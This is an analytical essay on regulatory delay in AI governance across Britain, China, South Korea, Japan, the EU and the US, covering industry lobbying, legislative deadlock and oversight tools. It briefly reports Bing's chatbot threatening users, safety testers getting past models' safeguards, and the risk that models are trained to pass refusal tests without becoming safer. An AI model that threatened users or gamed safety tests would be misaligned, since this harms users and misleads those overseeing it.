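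Labour promised to move sooner, and its manifesto for the July 2024 election committed it to binding regulation of the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. But the King's Speech that month, which sets out a new government's programme, listed no AI bill and said only that ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay aligned with the Trump administration, and in June that a broader bill was at least a year away. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness to a human rights inquiry repeated rumours that even the consultation had been delayed until the new year. The King's Speech of May 2026 did not mention an AI bill.

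Peers asked for an explanation in a June 2026 debate (Hansard, 2026). The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that AI has many uses and that regulators understand their own sectors, so the government prefers to regulate most AI systems at the point of use. This explains why a medicines regulator should oversee medical AI, but not why the government dropped a bill aimed at the few companies that develop the largest models. It is also a reason never to pass that bill, not just to delay it.

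Deadlock is an unlikely explanation, because Labour had won a majority of more than 170 in the House of Commons. The government could also legislate on AI when it wanted to. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told a hearing of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), that ministers had found a possible gap in the Online Safety Act, which did not cover some chatbots. They sought powers to close it through a bill already before Parliament. So the British record on frontier AI looks like strategic deferral.

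### What Britain learned while it waited

Britain has learned a lot about frontier models. In 2023 it gave an initial £100 million to a new taskforce to study them, and the taskforce became what is now the AI Security Institute. By June 2026, according to Lloyd, the institute had tested over 30 models, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings. That October, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in a statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that the institute had more than 100 technical staff. Later that month, HM Treasury announced another £120 million for the institute in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

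The institute has no legal power to see a model before release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models nor disclosure of incidents. It also does not oblige a company to act if the institute considers a model dangerous and the company disagrees. Narayan saw no need to put the institute on a statutory footing, since it already had better access to unreleased models than any comparable body. Lord Tarassenko, who proposed a bill to do so, was more worried that a future British government might close it overnight.

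It is less clear how the test results are meant to affect the decision to legislate. At the February 2026 hearing, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah noted that the institute's testers had got past the safeguards of every system in its December 2025 report. Narayan answered that he would never be complacent, but did not say what result would justify a law. In a September 2026 letter to the Commons committee's chair, Narayan (2026) said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but gave no date or condition for choosing one.

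The government has learned less about gaps in the law. In 2023, a Commons committee asked for an analysis of those gaps. Narayan told the February hearing that he had not seen a single review covering AI as a whole, and he could not say whether regulators outside his department had done their own. In January 2026 the government wrote to 19 regulators to ask how they would enable safe innovation with AI, not which harms their powers fail to cover. Narayan said that Ofcom, the communications regulator, had hired many more machine learning engineers. But another witness said that regulators in general were "not well resourced or empowered to address AI", according to a UK Parliament transcript.

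Lord Holmes, who opened the June debate, gave the example of young people who do not know that software rejected their job applications. Few of them can complain, so a government that relies on existing law has to look for such cases itself.

Parliamentary committees did much of the missing analysis. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026, lists ten gaps, including no compulsory incident reporting and no power to stop a release. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, found that no single body coordinates AI regulation and called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The campaign group Privacy International says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline for the government's reply has passed without any commitments.

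Ministers moved slightly towards regulation that autumn. A government spokesperson said that "we should not assume" the existing framework would always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would help it investigate how AI-related cyber incidents happen. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Smith is right, the government was using a cyber security bill to seek some of the access it declined to seek through an AI bill.

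### China

China's main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, and the final rules applied from 15 August. The regulator and six other government bodies changed the text substantially in those four months. The draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate, whereas the final version requires them to take effective steps to improve its accuracy. The final rules also exempt research and any system that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China.

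The regulator could work this fast because it relied on existing cybersecurity, data and privacy statutes and did not need a new one from the legislature. It also had practice from writing rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, and on deepfakes, which took effect in January 2023. An American agency that imposed comparable duties would have had to prepare for a lawsuit.

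The subject was also a political priority. The rules require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and a service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered. Through registration, the regulator learns about these services before the public can use them, while Britain's institute depends on companies' goodwill for that information.

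China has moved much more slowly on a general AI law and has not passed one. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. The 2025 plan omitted it and referred only to work on legislation for the healthy development of AI. In October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article, which took effect in January 2026, supports research and calls for better ethical rules and risk monitoring.

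China's generative AI rules show that the Cyberspace Administration can act quickly, but this does not establish that China could pass a general AI statute and is choosing to wait. A general statute is harder because ministries with different interests have to agree on matters such as liability, copyright and the duties of developers. If they were deadlocked, outsiders would see little of it because the ministries negotiate in private. The 2025 amendment is better evidence of choice, since it shows that the legislature could agree on a text about AI when the text was short and required little of companies.

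Even if China chose to postpone the general law, its reasons are hard to establish. The legislative plans list bills without giving reasons for dropping one. The State Council's 2017 AI strategy set a goal of having an initial system of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms by 2025, and officials could say that the narrower rules met it. The 2023 rules are labelled "interim" but have no expiry date.

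### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label some of its output. They must also manage the risks of the largest models and of "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring, lending and medical care. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), far less than a large company could be fined under the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

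South Korea has postponed enforcement of its AI duties, whereas the EU postponed the duties themselves. South Korea's duties have bound companies since January 2026, so regulatory lag in the strict sense ended then. The Ministry of Science and ICT announced that it would impose no fines for at least a year, to give companies time to prepare. During that time it would investigate companies only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights.

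The ministry has spent the year helping companies comply. Shim (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, regards this emphasis on guidance over punishment as a model for other countries. AWS sells AI services, so it has an obvious interest in that view. Six months after the act took effect, companies were still asking how to tell whether a system counts as high-impact, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). Amendments that took effect in July asked public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy, and supported people who have difficulty using AI, but did not clarify how to identify a high-impact system.

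In August the government also published national ethics principles for AI. Lee (2026), in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, quotes experts who thought the principles were closer to a declaration of values than to rules. The government said that sector-specific checklists and guidance based on real cases would come later.

A regulator can use a grace period to learn which duties companies misunderstand. But the ministry investigates so rarely that it misses some of this information, because the companies that ask for help are probably not the ones ignoring the law. Fines could start on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. The ministry promised a grace period of "at least" a year, so it is free to extend it.

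### Japan

In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed a law to promote the development and use of AI, and it took full effect that September. The law requires companies that use AI in their business to cooperate with government policy, but sets no penalty for those that don't. It also created a headquarters, led by the prime minister, to plan AI policy across the government. The cabinet adopted its first basic plan that December.

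The Japanese government's reason was concern that the country was falling behind in using AI. It had little to do with waiting for the technology to settle. A government survey published in 2024 found that only 9% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China. Officials also argued that existing laws and voluntary guidelines could deal with many of the risks.

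Unlike the British government, the Japanese government has a legal duty to gather information. It must follow developments at home and abroad, analyse cases in which misuse of AI has violated people's rights, and consider what to do about them. It can then advise or guide the companies involved. In January 2026, for example, after people had used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, the government asked the chatbot's provider to improve the safeguards and said it would consider other measures if that failed. The request carried no fine, though the company may have taken it seriously because a stricter law could follow.

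The government must also review how the law is working, in light of changes in society and developments abroad, and act if necessary. But the law sets no date for the review and no level of misuse that would show cooperation had failed.

### Who waited with a plan to learn?

| Government | What it held back | Stated reason | Information gathered | Date or condition for deciding again | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
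| United Kingdom | Law on frontier AI | At first, to avoid hasty rules; later, a preference for regulating at the point of use | Tests of over 30 models, but no overall review of legal gaps by February 2026 | Monitoring of regulators (2023), then a promised bill (2024) | No |
| China | General AI law | None in the legislative plans | Registrations and security assessments | Draft listed in the plans for 2023 and 2024 | No |
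| South Korea | Fines and most investigations | To give companies time to prepare | Companies' questions and difficulties | January 2027 at the earliest | Not yet due |
| Japan | Penalties | To encourage use of AI; existing law covers many risks | Developments abroad and cases of misuse | Review of the law, without a date | No date to keep |

All four governments collected information, but a government is waiting with a plan only if that information has to lead to a decision. Britain had the outline of such a plan in 2023 and lost it. It then built the strongest testing body of the four, but its ministers are free to do nothing about an alarming result. China's regulator learns from registrations and can use what it learns in its next set of rules, but nobody outside the government can tell whether this brings the general law closer.

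Japan's law specifies what to study and requires a review, but leaves the timing open. South Korea is the only one of the four with a date, but the year is meant to show whether companies are ready to comply, not whether the duties reduce harm.

### Are governments waiting for each other?

On 6 December 2026 the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law on frontier AI. He argued that no single country could pass such a law, and that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it tried (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Neither reason concerns uncertainty about the risks of frontier AI.

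The more common version of this argument concerns investment. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game in which countries compete for companies and money. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply with the rules or evade them. If they evade them, the government either enforces the rules more strictly or tolerates the evasion. A company that finds the rules too costly can also leave. Because companies can play one country off against another, each government has a reason not to regulate first.

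Suppose that two countries are each considering a rule worth 10 to them. A country that regulates alone loses investment worth 15, so it ends up 5 worse off than if neither had regulated. If both regulate, companies can't avoid the rule by moving between them, and each country gains 10. Each government will therefore wait if it expects the other to wait. Once one regulates, the other's best choice depends on how much of the lost investment it can attract. It does better to regulate too and gain 10 if staying unregulated would bring it only 5, but it does better to stay out if it would gain the full 15.

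A government may say it is waiting for other countries to regulate AI, but an observer can tell whether it means this only after they do. If it was really waiting for them, it will then act; otherwise, it will find another reason to wait.

Britain's record on this test is mixed. It moved away from its own bill while the EU adopted binding rules for the most capable models in 2024 and California did so in 2025, so it was evidently not waiting for just any government to go first. The *Guardian*'s account suggests it was waiting for Washington in particular, which makes some sense because most of the leading developers are American. In the June debate one peer urged Britain to make testing compulsory "as the US has now done", but testing under the American order was voluntary.

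The next clear test will come in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the presidency to develop a global code on AI. If other countries agreed to binding rules and Britain still declined to adopt them, fear of going first could not be the reason. But if the code is voluntary, signing it would not show whether Britain would follow other countries in passing a law. Narayan had given another reason for not legislating. He said that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that this overstated the law. Even if Narayan were right, copyright law would not affect models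 that companies train abroad and sell in Britain.

South Korea passed a general AI law soon after the EU, without waiting for the United States, but the law's small fines and grace period are what one would expect from a government that wants to regulate without driving companies away. Japan regulated even more lightly. Neither country's approach proves that it feared losing investment, because a government that thought the risks were modest would have made the same choices.

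Better evidence would come from what companies invest. If rules drive investment away, data centres, research laboratories and start-up funding should grow more slowly in a country after it regulates than in a similar country that doesn't. And if governments wait because they fear losing investment, they should be more willing to regulate activities that cannot move. A company can train a model anywhere, but it must follow British law when it ranks applicants for British jobs, so a British government with this fear would postpone duties on developers and go ahead with duties on hiring software. Britain has introduced no special duty for either, which suggests that the fear is at most part of the explanation. AWS blames weaker investment on differences between national rules. If it is right, waiting would help only if the country later adopted the same rules as everyone else.

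Companies do sometimes leave or avoid a market because of its rules. Lancieri and colleagues note that Google and Meta left China over its censorship laws, and that Meta and Apple have delayed or withheld some AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. But Lord Black told peers that Google had responded to binding British requirements on its search engine by giving publishers more control over their work worldwide. Google earns money from searches in Britain, though, while a developer earns nothing by showing an unreleased model to the AI Security Institute. British officials fear that the institute could lose this early access if a new regulator is created, according to the *Guardian* report that Constantin cites. The institute could lose it even if every company kept selling its models in Britain.

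Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Whether companies would accept those terms depends partly on the size of the market. The EU has about 450 million people and Britain fewer than 70 million, so a developer might accept rules from the EU that it would not accept from Britain. South Korea is a closer comparison, with about 52 million people and duties that already bind foreign developers. If developers keep releasing their newest models there on time after the ministry begins to impose fines, Reynolds's argument will be much weaker.

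## Is the waiting used to learn, or does it reflect industry pressure and deadlock?

A government that says it needs more evidence before making a rule may mean it, or it may be repeating an argument from companies that oppose the rule, and the wording sounds the same in either case. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) presents both statements beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing California's SB 1047, with the topics removed, and asks readers to guess which is which.

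Calls for more evidence on AI strikingly resemble those made about tobacco and climate change, but those cases are famous because the doubters were wrong. With recombinant DNA, further evidence showed that the first guidelines were stricter than they needed to be. So a call for more evidence can be sincere and even correct, and we can't tell from its wording whether it is.

### Rules that produce evidence

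Casper and his co-authors, who work on AI safety, offer a better way to tell. They separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers do their work. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to adopt process regulation now. They list 15 process regulation goals for AI, including registering the most advanced models, assessing their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

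Their main reason is that evidence of harm does not build up by itself. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because the documents could be used against them in court. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth.

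By Casper and colleagues' count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures and partly adopted five as of February 2025. Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute to study AI. American states have since added several of the others.

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers made the best-known case for the opposite emphasis. They wrote that the risks a "highly committal policy" addresses should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt it. They wanted research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with, say, a search engine. If a would-be poisoner can learn from a chatbot only what any library offers, restricting the chatbot burdens its other users without protecting anyone.

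Casper and colleagues reply that the group's milestones are too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have reached them. They also point out that five of the article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. A note was added to the article in October 2024 saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations. A financial interest is a reason to check the group's argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

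The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, to which Bommasani and Casper contributed, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on thin evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence could leave them unprepared for a sudden jump in capability.

The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest, since both want a registry of models, incident reporting and monitoring after release. The 2024 article contained no recommendations for regulators on any of these. But in a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and a larger group argued that policy should speed up the production of evidence. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom commissioned the advice published as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), and California turned much of it into a disclosure law.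 The camps still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts what companies may build or sell.

This agreement suggests a test. Anyone who sincerely wants more evidence should support a rule that would produce it, unless the rule's burdens outweigh the value of the evidence. In the option-value model, such a rule makes waiting more likely to be worthwhile. Newsom passes this test because he signed the disclosure law.

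In other cases, it is harder to tell whether the waiting is used to learn. Discussing the new Trump administration's priorities, Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre on geopolitics, said there "hasn't been massive evidence" of AI discrimination. The assessments required by Colorado's 2024 act would have produced some evidence, yet the federal government joined the lawsuit against the act. Because the act also imposed a duty to prevent discrimination, an opponent may have objected to that duty and not to the assessments. Reactions to a law that required only assessments would show more clearly whether opponents object to gathering evidence.

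Companies may resist even pure disclosure because the information could lead to lawsuits or stricter rules. Casper and colleagues accept this possibility, but reply that those consequences would follow because the information had persuaded someone. That is a good answer for the public, but it won't reassure the companies. Their view that the burden is slight is less convincing, because registering a model takes only paperwork while independent risk assessments take months of skilled work.

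*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments to US federal agencies on 40 AI proposals and requests for information. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as comments from businesses. Tran and colleagues think this conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a potential delay tactic. The finding is suggestive, but a company can describe its own test results without citing anything, and trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited about 1.7 times as many sources as individual businesses did.

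### Does influence change decisions?

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The interviewees came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly American, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

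| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding and shaping academic research | 10 |
| Managing information, usually by withholding it | 9 |
| Status as technical experts or celebrities | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
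| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Obstructing procedure | 1 |

Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviews touched on a common warning from critics of AI regulation, that big companies will use strict rules to shut out competitors. Most interviewees feared weak rules or no rules at all. But most also thought that companies had not yet captured US policy, which the study defines as requiring both industry influence and a result that harms the public interest. The counts show what informed outsiders worried about in early 2024, but they don't measure how well any channel of influence works. Only one interviewee mentioned obstruction, suspecting that some companies were deliberately slowing the bodies that write AI standards. That interview took place more than a year before the European standards bodies missed their first deadline.

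Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, found 249 instances of what they class as capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. They say they did not try to measure the extent of capture, and their count depends on what journalists chose to report.

It is much easier to show that companies have access to policymakers than to show that they change decisions. Industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, and 77% of the AI meetings that senior European Commission officials registered that year were with industry. To show that a decision changed, a researcher needs to know what the government would have done otherwise. Public comments offer a rare chance to find out, because agencies publish the proposal, the comments and the final rule. But the studies of comments that Tran and colleagues review have mixed results. Some find that businesses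 have outsized influence on final rules, while large computational studies find at best a weak link between what commenters ask for and what they get. In one study of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

The 2025 campaign to pause the EU's AI Act shows how hard it is to tell learning from industry pressure. On 3 July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission in an open letter to pause both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models for two years. A Commission spokesman said the next day that there would be no pause. The general-purpose rules began to apply a month later, as planned, but in November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

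The companies got a shorter delay than they wanted, and it covered half of what they had asked for. Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call for simpler rules. But the standards and national authorities were also late, and would have been late without the letter. The campaign may have affected how long the postponement lasted, or how many other changes came with it. The Commission's internal drafts from that autumn would be better evidence of the campaign's influence than the letter or the outcome.

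### Money in the 2026 elections

American companies and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the industry's committees aimed to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who promote them. A rival network, Public First, supported candidates who favour AI safety rules, with money from Anthropic and others. AI companies therefore do not share a single position on regulation.

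According to figures from The Intercept, reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had written an AI bill in the New York legislature and was running for Congress. He lost in June. He told The Intercept that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

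The committees were more cautious in the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes them changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans the committees backed lost, and that Public First called this "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

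Neither result provides much evidence about whether money delays rules. Republicans lost widely in November, with or without help from AI companies. Bores's defeat did not undo New York's RAISE Act, which the governor had signed six months earlier. If the spending works, it probably does so by discouraging other legislators from sponsoring such bills, and nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to write. A watchdog also alleges that Leading the Future broke disclosure rules by routing more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. The FEC would have to rule on that allegation, but it has no quorum.

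Industry influence can produce early rules as well as late ones. Dickinson warns that legislators who know little about AI will seek advice from the dominant companies, which have their own interests. One of Wei's interviewees, a former congressional staffer, thought that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that only their competitors have to change. On this view, waiting protects the public only if the government uses the time to find its own advisers.

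### The race argument

Some opponents of regulation argue that the United States is in a race with China and must not slow down, rather than asking for more evidence. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each month gained by moving faster does more for national security than removing any risk through oversight would. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that all three assumptions behind this belief are wrong.

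One assumption is that a country can turn a short period of rapid AI development into a lasting lead. Supporters cite the cost of data centres, American controls on chip exports and the trouble customers have in switching systems. Abiri counters with a public ranking based on people's comparisons of chatbots' answers. In that ranking, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China.

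Comparing models by which answers people prefer may miss differences in harder work, and the best openly released Chinese models were still some months behind the American leaders in late 2026. A stronger reply is that delay matters even though leads are short. If a rival is six months behind, a rule that delays the leader by three months halves the lead. And if AI speeds up AI research, even a lead of a few months could grow.

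The argument also assumes that safety rules slow companies down a great deal. Abiri cites industries in which regulation accompanied faster progress. The FDA's median review time for new drugs, for instance, fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after a 1992 law let it charge companies fees. He adds that China regulates too, and that Baidu's chatbot waited about six months for its security assessment. But the FDA example shows that a better-funded regulator works faster, not that review causes no delay, and Baidu's wait was as long as some of the leads that Abiri calls fleeting. He also concedes that bad rules do harm, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank financial reforms cost American banks over $50 billion a year. How much a company is slowed depends on the rule. Publishing a safety framework takes a large developer little time, while waiting for a licence before each release could take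 months.

The last assumption is that getting ahead makes a country safer, even with fewer safeguards. Abiri thinks an unregulated race spreads tools for disinformation and biological weapons to everyone, and pushes developers to release systems they can't control. The best reply is that one country's rules don't bind its rivals. If China will build a dangerous system anyway, an American rule may remove only the American system, which might have helped with defence. A country with a comfortable lead can also pause for safety work. That last point holds only if the leader would actually pause, and a government that treats every month as decisive has no obvious time to do so.

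A government that accepts the race argument is choosing to wait so that it can protect its lead in AI, not so that it can learn about the risks. New evidence of harm would end the delay only if the harm threatened that lead. The argument may be sincere, and it also suits companies that want fewer rules. One of Wei's interviewees said that companies regularly make this argument to policymakers.

### When a bill is blocked

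Industry pressure and deadlock can look alike because either can keep a legislature from passing a law. Suppose 40 of 100 senators want a strict AI law and would vote against a weak one that overrides state laws. Another 35 want the weak law and oppose the strict one, and 25 want no federal law. Three-quarters want a federal law, but neither bill gets the 60 votes it normally needs. If an accident persuades ten of the senators who wanted no law to support the weak one, it still has only 45 votes. If instead 25 of the senators who want the strict law decide that the weak one is better than nothing, it passes with 60 votes, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

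When a government decides to wait, the decision can be traced to whoever made it. The British government had the votes for a frontier AI bill and did not introduce one, and Newsom vetoed a bill that the legislature had passed. In a deadlock, bills stop at different points for different reasons. Deadlock can also stop deregulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the Senate then removed. Congress ended up neither regulating AI developers nor preventing the states from doing so.

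| What an observer can check | Waiting to learn | Industry pressure | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that only require disclosure | Adopted during the wait | Resisted, or made voluntary | Supported, but tied to disputed terms |
| New evidence of harm | Brings a decision closer | Meets a new argument for delay | Matters only if it moves those who can block |
| What ends the wait | An answer to a stated question | Public anger, or companies deciding they want a rule | A compromise or an election |

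Industry pressure and deadlock often work together. When a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, opponents have to persuade only 41 senators to block it, and a president's veto can also stop it. Lobbying is therefore more effective in a legislature that is already divided, and a company that wants no law can sometimes prevent one by encouraging two groups of supporters to hold out for different bills.

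The new Congress will help separate these explanations. If a bill passes both chambers in 2027 and the president vetoes it, he will clearly be the main obstacle. If the Democratic leaders, who campaigned on the subject, never bring a bill to a vote, it will be harder to blame Republicans, although the leaders might hold back because they expect a veto.

More evidence alone will not break a deadlock, which is one reason to look at institutions as well as the technology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They value existing institutions as a source of stability but say those institutions need serious reform. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs faster than clinical trials can test them. Kapoor and colleagues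 treat that limit as real but changeable, and ask how to make testing faster and more efficient.

Much of the case for regulatory reform would hold even if AI stopped improving. OSHA took almost eight years on average to issue a workplace standard, even though most of the hazards were hardly changing. Some of the reforms would need votes from divided legislatures, but an agency can reorganise its own work without those votes.

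## What oversight suits regulators who cannot keep up?

If a regulator is late because it lacks staff, knowledge, legal power or a workable procedure, the remedy should supply whichever is missing. An agency can hire within its budget and publish guidance on its own authority, but it can gain new powers only if the legislature can still pass a statute.

### Hiring people who understand AI

An agency with its own engineers can check a company's safety tests, run others and notice when a rule no longer fits the technology. The best evidence for hiring comes from the FDA, which reviewed drugs faster after industry fees began to pay for more reviewers. But the FDA had a queue of similar applications, which extra reviewers could shorten. Extra staff would help less with a first rule on AI agents, where the agency must work out what to require.

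Money is a smaller obstacle to hiring AI specialists than it looks. Hiring 100 of them at $500,000 each would cost an agency $50 million a year, about as much as the two main AI super PAC networks spent on the 2026 primaries. The EU's AI Office also lost candidates because its recruitment was slow, and it could hire only EU citizens. Legislators can change hiring rules like these without matching Silicon Valley's salaries.

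Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that hiring is enough. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that a regulator can buy a car and crash it, but developers keep secret most of what it would need to know about a frontier model. An outside tester can ask a chatbot dangerous questions but can't see how often real users ask them, and the company may change the model after the test.

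Hadfield therefore wants a confidential government registry of frontier models. Developers would disclose how much data and computing power they used, what tests they ran and what they know about the risks. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could quickly halt its use by suspending the registration. The government could set up the registry without first deciding what makes a model safe, though it would still need people who can understand the disclosures.

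Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, go further in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), arguing that government engineers lack the incentives and support to invent new ways of regulating AI. Britain's AI Security Institute is a partial counterexample. Its testers have found ways past developers' safeguards, but finding a flaw is easier than inventing a test that shows a model is safe.

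### Duties that an agency can update

A legislature can put a broad duty in a statute and let an agency fill in and revise the details. The EU's AI Act does this for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

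This number is convenient because developers know it before they release a model, but it is a rough guide to danger. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, warn that better algorithms may produce the same abilities with less computing, and that companies may design models to stay just below the threshold. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, adds in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) that many thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which owe much of their ability to extra training after the main run.

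Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by three-quarters each year, which is close to the rate Ball reports. A developer that needed 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would need 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2025 and about 6 × 10²³ in 2026. The original threshold would then miss a model as capable as those it was meant to cover.

Article 51 of the Act addresses this problem by requiring the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. A change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. By comparison, the Digital Omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force, which was quick for an EU law. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as models above the threshold.

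A legislature has to grant this power expressly, as the Environmental Protection Agency found when it lost its 2014 case over greenhouse gas thresholds.

China has applied the same approach to what chatbots say. Its 2023 rules impose general duties, and a 2024 technical standard sets numerical requirements for some of them. According to Hadfield and Clark, a developer needs at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. Officials can change these figures without rewriting the rules. However, a developer may train its model to pass the test without making it safer in other conversations. Hadfield and Clark also say the effect on the quality and cost of the systems is unknown.

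Broad duties work badly when the agency lacks the expertise to fill in the details. The EU left many of the details for high-risk AI to standards bodies, which were late. Hadfield and Clark also object that company engineers should not decide what counts as discrimination. Some standards don't settle that question. Under one international standard for managing AI, a business must set objectives such as fairness but decides for itself what fairness requires.

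### Guidance and codes of practice

Soft law is faster because an agency can usually publish guidance without a statute or a full rulemaking. For example, independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in under a year. They finished about ten weeks late, but before the duties it covers began to apply in August 2025.

Companies have a reason to follow the code because the AI Act imposes binding duties. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses, as Meta did, has the same duties and must show compliance in another way. Without such duties, the companies that most need to change their behaviour have the least reason to follow a code, as was the case with American children's websites under self-regulation in the late 1990s.

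Reuel and Undheim accept soft law as a way to try out future rules but consider it insufficient. They want governments to make minimum safety standards binding now and revise them as knowledge improves. This is sensible where an agency knows of at least one useful precaution. For newer risks, the agency may responsibly be able to offer only guidance for a while.

### Trials under supervision

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries a product on real customers under the supervision of a regulator, which often relaxes some of the usual rules. The regulator can see how the product works before writing general rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened an influential sandbox for financial companies in 2016, and the AI Act requires every EU member state to set up or join at least one for AI.

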